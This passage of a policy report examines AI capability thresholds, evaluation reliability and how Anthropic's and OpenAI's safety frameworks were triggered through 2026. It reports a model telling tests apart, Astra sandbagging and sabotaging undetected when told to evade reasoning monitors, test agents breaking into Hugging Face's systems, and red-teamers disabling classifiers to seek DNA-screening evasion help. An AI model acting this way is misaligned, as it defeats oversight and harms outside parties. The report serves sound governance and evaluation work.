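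The officials kept updating the number when they needed a different indicator. Regulators could repeat this mistake with compute thresholds, which over time cover more harmless models and also miss more capable ones. Raising the threshold would exempt more of the harmless models but miss even more of the capable ones, while lowering it would catch more capable models but also cover more harmless ones. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend procedures for changing the metric as well as its value.

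Winter and Bullock suggest stating a rule's purpose in its text, so that courts and officials can interpret the proxy in light of that purpose, and regularly reviewing whether the proxy still works. They acknowledge that agencies often treat such reviews as a formality. Their more encouraging example is the US Commerce Department, which restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia redesigned its chips to stay within the limits. The department banned the redesigned chips too, but not until a year later, under a rule that took effect less than a week after it was announced.

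Capability evaluations are proxies as well, and they lose value when developers aim for high scores. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* compares the danger to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognised emissions tests and changed the car's performance during them. Developers can also spoil a test by accident. OpenAI disclosed that several standard benchmarks had got into GPT-4's training data, which makes a high score hard to interpret. A model's weights normally stay fixed during a test, so the article goes too far in suggesting that models adapt while being evaluated, but developers do choose and train the next version partly based on the results. The article recommends using several measures that constrain one another and giving every major evaluation framework an expiry date, after which regulators would have to validate it again.

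### Testing for help with a weapon

The most informative capability tests are often impossible to run. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper illustrates this with the tripwire about weapons advice to novices. Karnofsky describes four approaches, starting with the most relevant and ending with the most practical:

1. In the ideal experiment, researchers would tell determined people without expertise to produce and release a particular weapon. One group would have the model and a control group would not, and the researchers would compare how often each succeeded. Nobody could run this experiment, because it would involve releasing weapons.
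2. In a safe approximation, participants attempt laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest parts of the work but use a harmless substitute. This is possible, but it is expensive and takes a long time.
3. A human expert can play the part of a future AI model and advise participants over a chat service. This reveals nothing about any particular model, but it shows which steps are hardest and when advice helps. Researchers can then turn questions from the chats into quick tests for real models.
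4. The cheapest approach is a set of chemistry and biology questions. When Karnofsky wrote in 2024, most tests were of this simple kind.

The question set is deliberately easier than the real task. A model that does badly on it probably can't replace an expert adviser, so the developer can rule the danger out. A high score doesn't show that the model can replace one, because it might still be unable to notice what a novice is doing wrong in the laboratory.

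To rule out danger, testers must also get the model to show its full ability, so Karnofsky wants them to have skill, time and resources. A newer worry is that the model might recognise the test. METR's *Notes* reported in November 2026 that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of their behaviour from tests of their capabilities, often because something about the setting looks fake. A model would need this kind of ability to fail only capability tests on purpose, though the finding doesn't mean that models do this. Tests sometimes overstate a model's ability too, because it may have memorised answers to similar questions.

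Cheap tests such as question sets become less informative as models improve. Once a model does well on every question set, its developer can no longer use them to rule out the danger, and must either pay for slower experiments or act as if the model had reached the trigger threshold. Several developers reported being in roughly this position in 2025.

### How much evidence should be enough

Since no practical test is conclusive, drafters have to decide how likely the danger must be before the rule takes effect. To take some invented numbers, suppose that 10 percent of new frontier models have a dangerous capability. A test catches 80 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of the safe ones. For 1,000 models, the results would look like this:

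| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Cleared | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A flagged model has a 47 percent chance of being dangerous (80 out of 170), and a cleared one has a 2.4 percent chance (20 out of 830). Most flagged models are safe even though the test is fairly accurate, because safe models outnumber dangerous ones nine to one.

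Whether a 47 percent chance of danger justifies restricting a model depends on what the restriction costs and how much loss it would prevent. Suppose restricting a model costs $1 billion and, if the model is dangerous, prevents a $5 billion loss. The expected benefit is $5 billion multiplied by the chance of danger, which exceeds the cost when that chance is above 20 percent. The regulator should therefore restrict the flagged models and leave the cleared ones alone. A less effective restriction would require stronger evidence. If it prevented only half the loss, the chance of danger would have to exceed 40 percent.

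The assumption that 10 percent of tested models are dangerous matters just as much. If only 1 percent were, a flagged model would have a 7.5 percent chance of being dangerous, too low to justify the restriction. This is a good reason to keep a compute threshold as a filter. Testing only the largest models should raise the share that are dangerous, which would make a flagged model more likely to be dangerous.

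Now suppose the regulator adds a buffer by lowering the score at which the test flags a model. The test then flags 95 of the 100 dangerous models and 270 of the 900 safe ones. The lower score adds 15 dangerous models and 180 safe ones, so only 7.7 percent of the extra flagged models are dangerous. Because that is below 20 percent, the buffer does more harm than good at these stakes, even though 26 percent of all flagged models are dangerous.

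If the loss would be $50 billion, the answer changes, and the regulator should act when the chance of that loss is above 2 percent. The table adds the cost of the restrictions to the losses from dangerous models left unrestricted.

| Policy for the 1,000 models | Total if each loss is $5 billion | Total if each loss is $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict none | $500 billion | $5,000 billion |
| Restrict all | $1,000 billion | $1,000 billion |
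| Test without a buffer | $270 billion | $1,170 billion |
| Test with a buffer | $390 billion | $615 billion |

At the higher stakes, using the test without a buffer is worse than restricting every model, because a cleared model still has a 2.4 percent chance of being dangerous. Adding the buffer makes the test useful again, but it also means restricting 270 safe models. Their developers would have a legitimate complaint, and a more accurate test would help them more than a higher threshold.

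Using several tests is another way to trade missed dangers against false alarms. *MAIAM*, for example, would assign a system to the strictest category that any of its criteria indicates. If three independent tests each had the original test's error rates and any one could trigger the rule, they would catch 99 percent of dangerous models and flag 27 percent of safe ones. If all three had to agree, they would flag almost no safe models but miss nearly half the dangerous ones. In practice the tests would not be independent, since a model that hides its abilities from one would probably hide them from the others.

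A buffer also has to leave enough time to finish the safeguards. In the vetted-customers rule, the danger begins at around 8 hacking exercises out of 10 and the trigger fires at 6. Suppose a developer's models manage one more exercise every two months and its safeguards take four months to finish. A threshold of 6 then leaves just enough time if the institute tests constantly. If it tests only every two months, a model may be close to 7 before anyone notices, so the threshold should be 5. If progress then doubles in speed, the threshold has to fall to 2, where it would catch many harmless models. Testing faster or having safeguards ready earlier would be better than continually enlarging the buffer.

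### Thresholds that move

Drafters can avoid guessing how large a buffer they will need by letting the threshold move. The simplest way is to tie it to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning calculate that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run would apply to 14 to 16 models each year, while the number above a fixed threshold each year would keep growing.

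A relative threshold covers a fairly steady number of models, which is convenient for a regulator with limited staff, but a model doesn't become less dangerous when larger ones appear. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at 5 times a year. If the threshold were a tenth of the largest run, and that run took 10²⁷ FLOP today, the threshold would be 10²⁶ now and 5 × 10²⁶ a year later. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would no longer be covered, even though it could help an attacker as much as before. A relative threshold is therefore a reasonable way to decide which models to test, but falling below it doesn't show that a model is safe.

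Mehta proposes a more elaborate system modelled on Basel III, the international banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Under Basel III, regulators can make banks hold extra capital when lending grows unusually fast. Mehta would similarly require extra testing, audits and limits on use from AI companies when capabilities surge, and relax these requirements in calmer periods. The proposal covers models that companies use internally.

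A model's category would depend partly on its training compute multiplied by a score for autonomy and another for reach, both between 0 and 1. Mehta works through a hypothetical research agent trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its autonomy score is 0.70 and its reach score is 0.15, which gives about 3.2 × 10²⁵, below the strictest category's threshold of 5 × 10²⁵. But the company has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so the autonomy score could be as high as 0.85 and the reach score as high as 0.25. The regulator uses these upper figures, which give 6.4 × 10²⁵ and put the agent in the strictest category. This buffer is sensible because a company can shrink it by disclosing more.

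Two further measures deal with testing. The company and outside experts have spent 1,680 hours trying to make the agent misbehave, but Mehta discounts hours by testers who lack independence or full access, which leaves 588, short of the illustrative minimum of 1,000. The agent also scores 0.62 for consistently safe behaviour under pressure, below a minimum of 0.75. It therefore loses permission to write to the company's software pipeline until an independent audit, and the company can't give it more users or tools in the meantime.

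The part that moves is an index of how fast these risk scores are rising across the leading companies, together with test results and the trend on benchmarks. If the index rises, the regulator would have to respond publicly and give reasons, but could decide not to tighten the rules, as bank regulators can when credit grows quickly. Mehta measures the index over weeks or a few quarters. He also wants requirements to tighten, without waiting for the index, when a model crosses a preset threshold for dangerous capabilities. This combination avoids much of the delay that made bank capital a late trigger.

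Mehta expects companies to game the scores, as banks have done by choosing favourable assumptions in their own risk models. Basel regulators responded with a floor, so that a bank's own calculation can't fall below 72.5 percent of the standard one. Mehta similarly proposes standard scoring tables, publication of both the company's score and the standard one, and outside audits. Moving thresholds may also help, since a company can't easily design a model to stay just below a threshold if it doesn't know where that threshold will be. But this also makes it harder for the company to plan its safeguards, and allowing such planning was one of the main reasons to announce rules in advance.

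Mehta's scoring is flawed because it measures autonomy relative to the most autonomous system so far, so a model's score falls when a rival builds a more autonomous one. If a new system halved the research agent's autonomy score, the agent's total would drop to 3.2 × 10²⁵ even on the cautious figures, and the agent would leave the strictest category without having become any safer. Fixed descriptions of each level of autonomy would avoid this.

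Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banking has limits. A bank's accounts have to balance, but auditors have no equivalent check on an AI model's capability. Investors continually reprice a bank's risk, but no market does this for AI risk. If a bank's buffers fail, a central bank can lend to it in an emergency, but nobody has a comparable remedy for a dangerous AI system that has spread. Mehta also argues, plausibly, that rules which relax in quiet periods are more likely to survive politically. But existing models stay just as capable in those periods, so relaxing how often companies must test new models would be safer than removing protections from models that already need them.

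## Company safety frameworks and what happened at their thresholds

Since 2023, AI developers have published triggers for their own models in frontier safety frameworks, and by late 2026 several models had reached these triggers. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months, and by March 2026 GovAI counted 12 companies with a framework.

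### How a framework works

A safety framework lists the risks a company is worried about, sets capability thresholds for each, names the safeguards a model needs once it reaches a threshold, and specifies who decides whether it has. One example is the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published in December 2023 and revised in April 2025.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds only for severe harms, which it defines as those that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the danger must also be plausible, measurable and new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI tracks three such risks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A serious danger that nobody knows how to test for gets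 no threshold, although requiring a danger to be measurable makes sense for a policy built on tests.

Each risk has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do all the engineering without a person. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes a High model as one that can either write working remote attacks on well-defended systems using zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy break-ins at companies or industrial sites. A Critical model can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected systems with no human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a goal.

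A model rated High needs extra safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, because it could do damage from inside the company. Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, staff describe the safeguards in a report, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews it and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. OpenAI therefore verifies for itself whether a model has reached a threshold and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough.

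### Anthropic's safety levels

The levels in Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, called AI Safety Levels or ASLs, were sets of safeguards. Under ASL-2, the baseline, Anthropic trained its models to refuse dangerous requests and protected the weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 safeguards had to withstand sophisticated attackers who were not working for a government. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels mostly undefined because it could not yet tell which safeguards would suit models several generations away.

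Anthropic's framework required the next level of safeguards for a model if it had reached the relevant threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was far enough below it. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic was to pause development and deployment. It dropped this pause commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic's policy always had an escape clause. GovAI notes that the 2023 version of the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In a close race between companies, that condition could be met at almost any time. OpenAI added a similar provision in 2025 that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk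 system without comparable safeguards, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*.

Anthropic had published eight versions of the policy by May 2026. The March 2025 version added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split the AI research threshold in two. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, and the upper one if it could dramatically speed up the scaling of AI.

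OpenAI and Anthropic differ most on cyberattacks. Anthropic's early policy listed cyber operations as a capability under assessment but not as a formal risk category, and the 2026 version doesn't mention them. Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, therefore had no cyber threshold to cross. GovAI guesses that Anthropic now considers cyber risks unlikely to end in catastrophe. A company's list of activations depends on both what its models can do and which risks it chose to include in its policy.

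### Eight announcements

The table lists what Anthropic and OpenAI announced between May 2025 and November 2026. It does not cover the whole industry, since Bengio and colleagues recorded early warning alerts at several developers in 2025 alone.

| Date | Model | Risk and threshold | What the developer concluded | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (ASL-3) | Not yet clear whether the model needed ASL-3 | Filters on requests and answers; over 100 security controls |
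| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | Biological and chemical, High | Treated as High | The safeguards tied to High |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI's newest model at the time | Cyber, High | The first model it treated as High | Pilot of a trusted-access scheme; $10 million in credits for cyber defence |
| 10 February 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | AI research, AI R&D-4 | Below the threshold, but increasingly hard to be sure | A published report on the risk of sabotage |
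| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI's Astra, before release | Cyber, Critical | Could not rule it out | Stricter isolation and monitoring; a halt to work that did not comply |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Cyber, Critical | Threshold met | Firmer refusals; live monitoring; restricted access to advanced cyber skills |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, as released | Biological and chemical, High | Treated as High as a precaution | Refusals, blocks and bans |
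| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | AI self-improvement, High | Rated High | Released with the model also rated Critical for cyber and High for biology |

In most of these cases, the developer acted because it could not rule out the dangerous capability, though it did not claim to know that the model had it.

### Claude Opus 4 and the third level

When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 3.7, it decided that the model could stay at ASL-2 but warned that near-future models might need ASL-3. Claude Opus 4 was the first model to launch under ASL-3, on 22 May 2025 according to Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. Anthropic kept Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside it, at ASL-2.

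Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes the decision to apply ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 as a precaution that the policy allowed. That seems a little generous to the company, because the policy required ASL-3 unless Anthropic had determined that the model was far enough below the threshold.

More testing has not settled the question. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so those tests no longer help it decide. It also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

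Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards against misuse are narrow. They are designed to stop long, step-by-step help with weapons, especially "universal" jailbreaks that repeatedly extract such help from a model, but not to block single facts that anyone can look up. Classifiers, which are separate AI models trained to recognise dangerous content, scan requests and answers in real time and block this help. Anthropic also looks for jailbreaks that got through, pays outsiders to find more, and trains new classifiers on what it learns.

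To protect the weights, Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to them, among many other controls. It also limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. Suppose a model's weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and the security system blocks any unusual outflow above 5 gigabytes an hour (both figures are invented). A thief who stayed below the limit would need more than 200 hours, so the security team would have over eight days to catch them. Anthropic called its actual limits preliminary and expected to tighten them.

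There is fairly good evidence that the threshold led Anthropic to build these protections. In October 2024, seven months before the launch, Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3, including the classifiers, the search for jailbreaks and many of the security controls. The company says the policy led it to do this work, but it has an interest in saying so, and it might have built some of the security anyway to protect a valuable asset. However, the classifiers look only for help with weapons of mass destruction, which fits the threshold much better than it fits any commercial need.

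Anthropic reserved the right to remove Opus 4's ASL-3 protections if it concluded that the model was below the threshold, but it continued to improve them. Its 2026 policy commits it to keep at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever competitors do.

Anthropic also hoped that crossing one of its thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to act. It now says this mostly failed, because a company that is unsure whether its own model is dangerous cannot make a strong case to anyone else.

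### OpenAI's biology ratings

OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its models were approaching the High threshold for biology. The next month it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code on a user's behalf, and said in the *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it would treat the launch as High.

The system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows in more detail how OpenAI arrives at such a rating. OpenAI thinks a novice's main obstacle is laboratory skill, especially know-how that nobody writes down. It therefore gave Astra four tests on diagnosing problems in experiments and compared its scores with those of human experts.

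| Test | Expert score used as threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse many questions about dangerous biology, so its raw score can understate its knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore also gives a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, which is the most cautious assumption. On the practical know-how test, this change alone moves Astra's score from well below the threshold to well above it.

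Astra passes three of the four thresholds when refusals are counted this way. OpenAI suspects two of those three tests are now too easy to be informative, and plans to consider dropping them. It treats the High rating as a precaution that laboratory studies could still overturn.

For the Critical threshold, OpenAI used four other tests, such as predicting which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, and Astra fell short on all of them. The thresholds for these tests are less firm, since OpenAI admits they were difficult to set and based several partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. So the rating depends on test results and at least two judgements, about how much expert-level skill is dangerous and how to treat refusals. OpenAI made both cautiously here, but readers can check this only because the company published the details.

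### Astra and the first Critical rating

OpenAI's cyber ratings rose faster. On a set of hacking exercises, GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI responded by planning as though every new model could reach High, so it began preparing safeguards before it had a model that needed them. In February 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the first model with a High cyber rating, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative* (2026).

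Six months later, after a few days of test results, OpenAI concluded it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It announced this the next day, 7 August. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company then paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, encrypted the weights, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing.

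The monitoring has its own small contingency rule. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, they are expected to pause the activity. Most organisations do the opposite and continue when an alarm is ambiguous. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

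On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI put little weight on this because the model had probably seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it remembered. On a new set of 20 recent flaws, it did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model with a High rating, and found two zero-days during the test.

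The most relevant evidence came from experiments in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and only supervised it. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a widely used web browser and run commands on the computer. The experts then realised this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

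Outside testing by the security company Irregular had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's threshold for a Critical rating requires attacks on "many" hardened critical systems, and the company could have argued that a browser and an operating system are not many. It chose the stricter reading, which is some evidence of good faith, although the rating delayed the release by only weeks.

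OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber skills. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempted cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, one safeguard had become less reliable. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning reveals less of what it is doing. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was more inclined than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security rules without being told to, and in most of its tests Astra was less inclined to.

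### The incident below the threshold

OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks that summer, but the threshold was probably not the main reason. Earlier, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. While it secured its research computers, OpenAI stopped training its latest models with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. It delayed its largest planned run for longer, until 28 August.

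Astra was not involved in the break-in, and OpenAI had never rated an earlier model Critical. The agents therefore presumably ran on a model below Critical, the level at which the framework required safeguards during development. OpenAI monitored its riskiest internal work at the time, but not every training run or test in which a model could use tools.

This is the most serious threshold failure in the record. The framework was based on the assumption that a model rated High was dangerous mainly when customers used it, but the incident suggests that such a model can also do harm while its developer is testing it. OpenAI now requires the new monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or tested with tools, and says it needs a broader approach than the current framework.

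The incident and the Critical rating came within weeks of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. Reaching the threshold led directly to the encryption of Astra's weights and the monitoring of all its work with tools. The two-week pause and much of the isolation of research computers resulted from the incident. A company that reached the threshold without such an incident might have done less.

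### From below High to High in eleven weeks

GPT-6 Astra did not reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement. In one test, OpenAI gave it 41 real bugs from the company's own research that had taken experienced staff hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78 percent of them, which was below the level that would indicate High. On 17 November, less than eleven weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and rated it High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

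That interval is short compared with the time it takes to build safeguards. Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 seven months before it activated the protections. At the pace of OpenAI's two releases, a developer that needed seven months and started only when its best model was just below a threshold would be several months late. OpenAI seems to have concluded that it should start earlier for biology. Although Astra is below the Critical threshold for biology on every test, OpenAI has begun drawing up scenarios and possible safeguards for that threshold, with help from a two-day workshop of 25 scientists and biosecurity experts.

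Outside testers can also find gaps in a developer's existing safeguards. The nonprofit SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, three weeks before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how testers switched off the separate biological classifiers and asked for help getting dangerous DNA orders past suppliers' screening. An early variant of the model rarely refused. SecureBio delivered its first findings on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. With the full safeguards on, the model had refused throughout, so the public would probably have been protected anyway. But the second layer of protection, the model's own refusals, was missing, and the test gave OpenAI time to restore it.

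### Missed requirements and changed rules

Anthropic has admitted to breaking its own policy in small ways. In October 2024 it reviewed the first year and reported four shortfalls:

- It finished one round of capability evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced some of the placeholder tasks in its test of autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage arguably required.
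- Some evaluations left out basic ways of getting the best from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or make several attempts.
- In one area, it did not design the tests to establish the buffer that the policy called for, which was equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale.

Anthropic judged that none of these had posed more than a minimal risk to safety. That judgment is easy to accept for the three days, which the company says it used to improve the tests. The weak testing methods matter more, because a model that doesn't show its full ability in tests can cross a threshold unnoticed. Anthropic thought this unlikely and had disclosed the gaps in an internal report.

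The company responded by tracking the gaps in its testing, but it also relaxed the rule, lengthening the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The new policy acknowledged that the company could not yet predict the buffer with confidence. The longer interval and the acknowledgment were both defensible, since rushing makes tests worse and a buffer that exists only on paper helps nobody. But models were improving quickly, so a longer interval called for a larger buffer.

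Anthropic's May 2025 change to its ASL-3 security standard is harder to defend. Among insider threats, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated employees compromised by a foreign state. On 14 May Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later it activated the standard for the first time. Anthropic called the revision minor, and said at the activation that it would keep working on defences against more sophisticated insiders. But employees with access are an obvious route for stealing model weights, and because Anthropic changed the standard before activating it, the company never had to meet the original version.

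Just before the launch, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, accused the company of a wider retreat. The post also pointed out that the United States had no binding rules for frontier AI, so all such plans were voluntary.

GovAI notes that any developer has a reason not to declare that it has reached a threshold if doing so would bring very burdensome safeguards or a pause. Anthropic gave this incentive as one justification for its 2026 rewrite. The announcements from 2025 and 2026 are not a hard test of the incentive, because Anthropic found ASL-3 manageable and OpenAI was able to release Astra within a month. A developer can also rewrite a requirement shortly before it would apply, as Anthropic did with its requirement on insiders, and then comply in full. A small number of admitted breaches is therefore weak evidence that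 the commitments were demanding.

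## Verifying that a trigger has been met and the safeguard is in place

When OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyberattacks, and when Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, each company ran the main tests, interpreted the results and reported on its own safeguards, which is an obvious conflict of interest. But even an assessor with no stake in the outcome can get one of these jobs wrong while doing the others well. Under the invented rule about vetted customers, the testing institute might miscount the hacking exercises a model completes. Or it might count six correctly, but then have to decide whether the model finished the sixth "without human help" if a tester restarted the model's computer halfway through. Even after everyone agreed that the restriction applied, the developer's website might still accept unvetted customers.

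Somebody therefore has to establish what the indicator reads, whether that reading meets the threshold, and whether the prepared measure is working. Anthropic divides these jobs as follows in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July:

| Question | Who answers it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| What does the indicator read? | Staff experts, who draft a risk report every three to six months | Outside reviewers, for some reports |
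| Does the reading meet the threshold? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy), who approve the report | The same reviewers, who can disagree in public but cannot overrule the company |
| Is the safeguard working? | Staff, with help from outsiders who look for jailbreaks | A roughly yearly review of whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not of the results |

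### A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the best-documented example of how hard these questions can be, because both the company and an outside evaluator tried to answer them in 2026. A model can meet the threshold by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which means within a factor of five. Anthropic does not think its models are close to that. The threshold also covers "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has several conditions:

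- Anthropic must "observe or expect" its models' overall capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate.
- The rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest progress it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
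- If the trend continued, it would have to seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means fitting two years of growth into one, according to a footnote. If developers use 3 times as much compute in a normal year and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, the effective scale of training grows 9-fold. At double the rate, it grows 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year, not 18-fold.

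This also differs from doubling what each researcher gets done, since doubling the input doesn't necessarily double the progress. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, under standard economic assumptions and if the new code was as good as the old. Others at METR disagree, and even if Kwa is right, the threshold might not be met.

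Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and acknowledges that it has "proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision excluded cases where AI tools only keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, because the threshold is supposed to detect the start of a self-reinforcing process. The revision took effect only a week before the date the next risk report covered, which looks awkward. But the available measurements showed progress speeding up, so this exclusion probably made no difference.

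### The readings from August to November

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, described the company's models as of 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic said that its leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

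METR read the private version and calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. On the footnote's scale, that is 76-fold growth in a year instead of 81-fold, a difference too small for any existing measurement to detect. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This seems right, because the public wording was accurate as a central estimate but did not disclose that the company thought it might already be over the threshold.

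The tests were also becoming less useful. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Model 2, an unreleased model for internal use, shows how much measured progress depends on the choice of indicator. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general capability index, or about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for the earlier Mythos 5.

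On 5 November METR published a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's capability index, a version of Epoch AI's index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures. The last column below converts them to the footnote's scale, assuming that each extra point on the index requires multiplying effective scale by the same factor.

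| Estimate | Acceleration | Yearly growth if the baseline is 9-fold |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it | 81-fold (17 to 729) |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 65-fold (27 to 470) |
| The same index, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 | 11-fold to 585-fold |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 | 22-fold |

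The threshold of 2 is well inside the 95 percent interval. If 1.9 is the middle estimate, the chance that the true figure was above 2 was a little under half.

Five days later, Anthropic declared in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate statement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. In the first version of the filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it reported that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

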